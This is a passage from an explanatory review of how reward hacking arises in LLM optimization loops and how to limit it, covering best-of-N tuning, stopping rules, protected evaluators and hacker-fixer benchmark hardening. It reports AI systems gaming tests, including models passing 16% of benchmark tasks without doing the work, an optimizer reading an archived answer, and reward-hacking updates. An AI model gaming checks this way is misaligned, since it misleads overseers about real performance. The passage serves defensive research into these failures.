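Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that as N increases in best-of-N sampling, the average true score changes direction at most once. It may keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best N to look for.

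Their method, HedgeTune, finds it from a set of responses that have both proxy and true scores. It can also tune a softer form of selection, which usually but not always picks the response with the highest score. In one test, the researchers made the proxy score misleading for only the top 5% of responses. When choosing among about 50 or more responses, the softer selection achieved a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N. HedgeTune requires someone to obtain the true scores, for example from experts or a much more expensive evaluator.

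*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) avoids the need to choose N by lowering the scores of unusual responses, for which the scoring model is least reliable. In its experiments, results kept improving as N grew, whereas ordinary best-of-N improved and then got worse. However, an excellent answer may also be unusual, so in a search for new mathematics the same penalty could remove the results people were looking for.

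### Stopping a loop early

These methods choose N for blind sampling. For feedback loops, *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) proposes a rule for when to stop and which version to keep. The rule uses results that most loops already produce. In each round, the evaluator runs the current version and the proposed one on the same validation tasks. For each task, let X be 1 if only the new version succeeds, −1 if only the current one does, and 0 if both succeed or both fail.

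The rule places an imaginary bet that the proposals are no longer worth their cost. Let ε be the smallest average gain worth paying for, which the researchers set at one percentage point. After each task, the stake is multiplied by

```
1 + λ·(ε − X)
```

where λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 0.4, a task that the new version newly solves multiplies the stake by 0.604, a task it newly fails by 1.404, and a task with no change by 1.004. A new bet starts in every round, so that early successes do not hide a later stall. When any stake reaches 20 times its starting value, the loop stops. It returns the version from just before the winning bet began.

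On SearchQA, a question-answering benchmark, a stopping rule ended a loop for improving written skills after round 4 of a planned 40 and returned the version from round 1. This used 91.6% fewer tokens than the full run, and accuracy on new questions was 82.43%, compared with 82.00% for the full run. Across three main benchmarks, the rule saved 48.4% to 91.6% of tokens. On one benchmark, it also stopped the loop before the point where the full run reached an update that hacked the reward.

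The guarantee is fairly weak. If the proposals stay worthwhile, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 rounds, but the full runs lasted 40. The rule also uses only the visible score, so an exploit that keeps raising that score would keep the loop running. The rule therefore limits waste more reliably than it limits reward hacking.

Stopping early loses more on some tasks than on others. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that on mathematical problems, the late stages of a run mostly adjusted numbers in a program. Tuning one program from the middle of a run with ordinary Bayesian optimization often matched or beat the final result. But the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent descended from two agents that performed worse than their parents, so stopping at the first long stall could have missed it.

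### Caps on steps and spending

The simplest limit is a fixed number of attempts or a fixed budget. It needs no statistics, and it reduces the damage if a loop goes wrong unexpectedly. In the transcript bound, the gap shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of queries, so cutting 100 exact scores to 25 halves it from 0.59 to 0.30. The count has to include every run that uses the same test items, because a team that restarts its loop after reading the results is still learning about the same test.

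Capping the length of each run can do no harm or can make results much worse. Oved and colleagues varied both the number of runs and their length. On one task, the best length was well below the one researchers commonly use, and the money was better spent on more runs. But the best balance between number and length changed with the task, the search method and the total budget. With a four-hour cap, ScienceFlow, the system for machine-learning competitions, would have lost more than a third of its medals.

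### Protected evaluators, hidden tests and exact checkers

A system that prevents an optimizer from touching the tests is a stronger safeguard than an instruction not to touch them. Bertran and colleagues kept the validation examples out of the agents' workspace and let the agents reach them only through a program that returned the permitted reply. Separating the evaluator in this way takes some engineering work but does not make honest improvement any harder. Stored answers also have to be kept out of reach, since an optimizer in the spacecraft experiments read an archived answer.

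Hidden tests add a check on whether the visible score still reflects performance on new items. With 1,000 new items and one finished candidate, the bound on the gap is only 0.043. The test stays hidden only as long as its results don't influence the search. If engineers restart the loop after seeing a poor hidden score, they pass information about the test into the search, and they eventually need new items. Setting items aside also leaves fewer to guide the search, which matters when each one requires an expert or an experiment.

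An exact checker removes the sampling problem because it proves a property instead of estimating it. Jain and colleagues tested how much the timing of the check matters. In one docking experiment, a search that reserved places for designs with a valid certificate found new certified designs in every run. The same search without that rule found none. When the researchers tried to certify its 9,399 controllers afterwards, they succeeded with two. Checking during the search therefore steered it towards designs that could be proved safe, rather than only filtering the results.

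Each check took milliseconds. The main drawback was that the search could only set numbers in controllers and certificates of a fixed form. A proof also covers only the stated property under the stated model. When Jain and colleagues changed how their equations treated motion between time steps, the ranking of the best pursuit designs changed. People still have to decide whether the property and the model are the right ones.

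### Finding the holes before the loop does

Most tasks have no exact checker, so engineers must repair the evaluators they have. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, first measured how many need repair. They told three leading models to look for ways to pass 1,968 benchmark tasks without doing the work. The models managed this on 323 tasks (16%) without seeing the scoring code.

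The researchers then automated the repairs with three agents. A "hacker" tries to pass the test dishonestly, a "fixer" changes the test to block whatever worked, and a "solver" checks that an honest solution still passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out. The hacker can read the scoring code, which makes up for some lack of skill. Fixers working on different tasks share their repairs.

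The hacker and fixer used Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly weak model. The researchers then used two stronger models to attack the result on one KernelBench task. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of honest solutions that passed.

| Version of the test | Attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Attacks by Claude Opus 4.7 | Honest Gemini solutions | Honest Claude solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
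| Original | 76 | 61 | 98 | 90 |
| Hardened without code access or shared repairs | 20 | 61 | 98 | 90 |
| Hardened by the full loop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full loop, after a final correction | 0 | 0 | 98 | 92 |

In the third row, the hardened KernelBench test rejected every honest attempt by the two models. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with a single stored solution, and the fixers then blocked a standard programming method that this solution didn't use. One more request to the fixer, with an example of a rejected honest solution, corrected this without letting any of the attacks back in.

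Each model made 49 attacks, so a true success rate of up to about 6% could still have produced no successes. More importantly, the attacking models never received their scores. The researchers collected the attacks once and ran the same programs against each version of the test. An optimizer in a feedback loop would receive the score of a failed attack and could try another, so the 0% rate may not hold in such loops.

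Results on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks were more modest. The success rate of attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 39% to 17%, and that of attacks based on published weaknesses fell from 50% to 39%. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In a feedback loop, rejecting more honest attempts would discard real improvements and might push the model towards whatever narrow style the test accepts. The experiments cost about $5,000 in total for model use, which is cheap for a shared benchmark but expensive for a single internal task at a company.

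Some tests can't be repaired this way. In one task, an agent must erase a file securely, but from inside the test environment, secure erasure looks the same as ordinary deletion. Engineers would have to rebuild the environment to tell the two apart.

### Review before a change persists

An agent can try thousands of changes in an isolated copy without affecting anyone. The risk comes when a change reaches the prompt, memory or code that later tasks will use. Requiring approval only at that point lets the search run freely and leaves far fewer changes to review. Google did this with AlphaEvolve's circuits and compiled code, which engineers reviewed before use.

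Approval also limits overfitting if the loop receives only a pass or fail result for each change. In the earlier table, a loop that makes 100 proposals and stops after five approvals has a gap guaranteed to be at most 0.10, compared with 0.19 when any number can pass. But a sixth good change then has to wait for new test items.

Reviewers can easily spot some kinds of damage. Wahi reports an incident in which wrongly labelled data led a prompt optimizer to delete correct compliance rules, which anyone comparing the two versions would have noticed. The change that copied the judge's vocabulary would have looked harmless, so reviewers also need results from a separate test. The model's review of its own search is a poor substitute, because self-critique has given inconsistent results on kernels and scheduling problems.

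Rollback limits how long a bad change lasts. Keeping a copy of every version is easy, but restoring an old one discards the useful lessons learned since. Small, separate changes reduce that loss because engineers can remove one lesson and keep the rest.
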